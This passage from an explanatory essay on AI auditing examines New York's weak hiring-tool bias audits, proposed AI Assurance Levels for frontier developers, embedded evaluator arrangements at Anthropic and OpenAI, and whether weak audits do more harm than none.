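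Outsiders can expose a weak audit of a chatbot more easily than a weak bias audit of a hiring tool, at least for faults that prompts can reveal. A buyer can often send prompts to a chatbot before signing a contract, but only employers and vendors have the applicant data needed for a bias audit.

### Assurance levels and embedded evaluators

Some researchers want auditors to state how much certainty their audits offer. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of the companies that build the most advanced models.

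| Level | What the auditor does | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Examines particular systems for a limited time and relies heavily on what the company provides | The best of current practice |
| AAL-2 | Sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and assesses the company as a whole | Near-term goal for the leading companies |
| AAL-3 | Takes still less for granted and examines more of the company | Not yet feasible |
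| AAL-4 | Monitors continuously and can rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

Such a scale would make some forms of audit-washing harder, because a company could no longer use the same word for a two-week test and a long inspection of its records. But a level describes how the auditor worked, not what the auditor found, so a thorough AAL-2 audit could still have alarming results. A buyer who treated the level as a safety grade would make the same mistake as one who reads a management certificate as a product test.

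Brundage and colleagues also want each finding to come with the conditions under which it holds, and to expire when those conditions change. For example, a finding about a mail assistant might hold only while the assistant has read-only access, and would expire as soon as the supplier added a "send" button.

To protect auditors' independence, the paper calls for them to disclose their financial ties, for standard contract terms so that companies can't shop around for a lenient auditor, and for a waiting period when people move between auditing and the AI industry. It also calls for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. The paper's many contributors include staff of organisations that evaluate AI companies, and of AIUC, which certifies and insures AI agents. These organisations would benefit from a larger audit market, although some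 of the proposals would restrict how they work.

Two leading developers moved towards giving outside evaluators deeper access later in 2026. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six staff of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, access similar to an employee's. It compared them to the examiners who work inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Anthropic's other outside evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

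In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four outside assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed.

These terms fix the worst flaw of the New York system, which let an employer pay for an audit and then keep all of it private, but the remaining limits matter. When METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could speed up other developers. That reason is plausible, and METR still published its conclusion. But outsiders couldn't check METR's reasoning, so they had to trust its judgment instead of Anthropic's. That is an improvement if METR is competent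 and independent, which makes the rules on conflicts of interest more important.

Both arrangements are also voluntary and apply to companies that build models. A law firm's mail assistant usually comes from another supplier, which decides what the assistant can read and send. Even a year-long METR review of Anthropic might therefore not cover those permissions.

A law signed in July 2026 makes Illinois the first US state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). New York's experience suggests that the results will depend heavily on who decides what the audit covers, whether outsiders can see enough of the report to find mistakes, and whether the state checks the auditors' work.

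### Whether a weak audit is worse than none

A weak audit can do harm if people stop checking for themselves. Suppose 100 products have a serious fault and buyers' own checks would catch 30 of them. An audit then catches 10 of the 100. If buyers all keep checking, they catch 30% of the remaining 90, or 27, and the total rises to 37. If half of them skip their checks because of the audit, they catch only about 14, and the total falls to 24. In this example, the audit does more harm than good if buyers catch fewer than 20 of the faults it missed.

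The New York studies didn't measure whether anyone relaxed in this way. Job applicants probably didn't, because the audit reports were hard to find. The students clicked through an average of 19 pages looking for an audit, often without finding one. Employers are more likely to have relied on the audits, since a vendor could hand them a page of passing results. Some early news coverage also misled the public by reporting that the law made companies prove their software was free of bias.

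The opposing view is that a new profession has to start somewhere. New York's law created paid work for auditors and required publication of the documents in which Gerchick and colleagues found the random scores and missing applicants. Without that requirement, researchers would have had much less to examine. Gerchick and colleagues' proposals for future laws include a central archive, a standard format and permanent copies of old audits, all of which respond to problems they met in New York. Brundage and colleagues similarly recommend AAL-1 as a starting point while auditors develop the means to do more.

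New York's audits showed little sign of improving on their own. Gerchick and colleagues found 2024 versions of 13 of the 25 reports from 2023. Almost all had the same auditor and type of data as before, and some seemed to reuse data from the same period. One year is a short time and 13 reports are a small sample, but employers had no strong reason to pay for better audits while the city was finding one problem in 32.

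Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Outsider Oversight*, compared audit systems in finance, environmental protection, health and other fields. They concluded that audits alone are unlikely to make companies accountable and that third-party oversight needs well-designed institutions around it. The New York evidence supports this conclusion. Weak audits can lead to better ones if outsiders can read them and someone with power acts on the mistakes. In the first two years, outsiders in New York had only partial access to the audits, and people with power did almost nothing about the mistakes.
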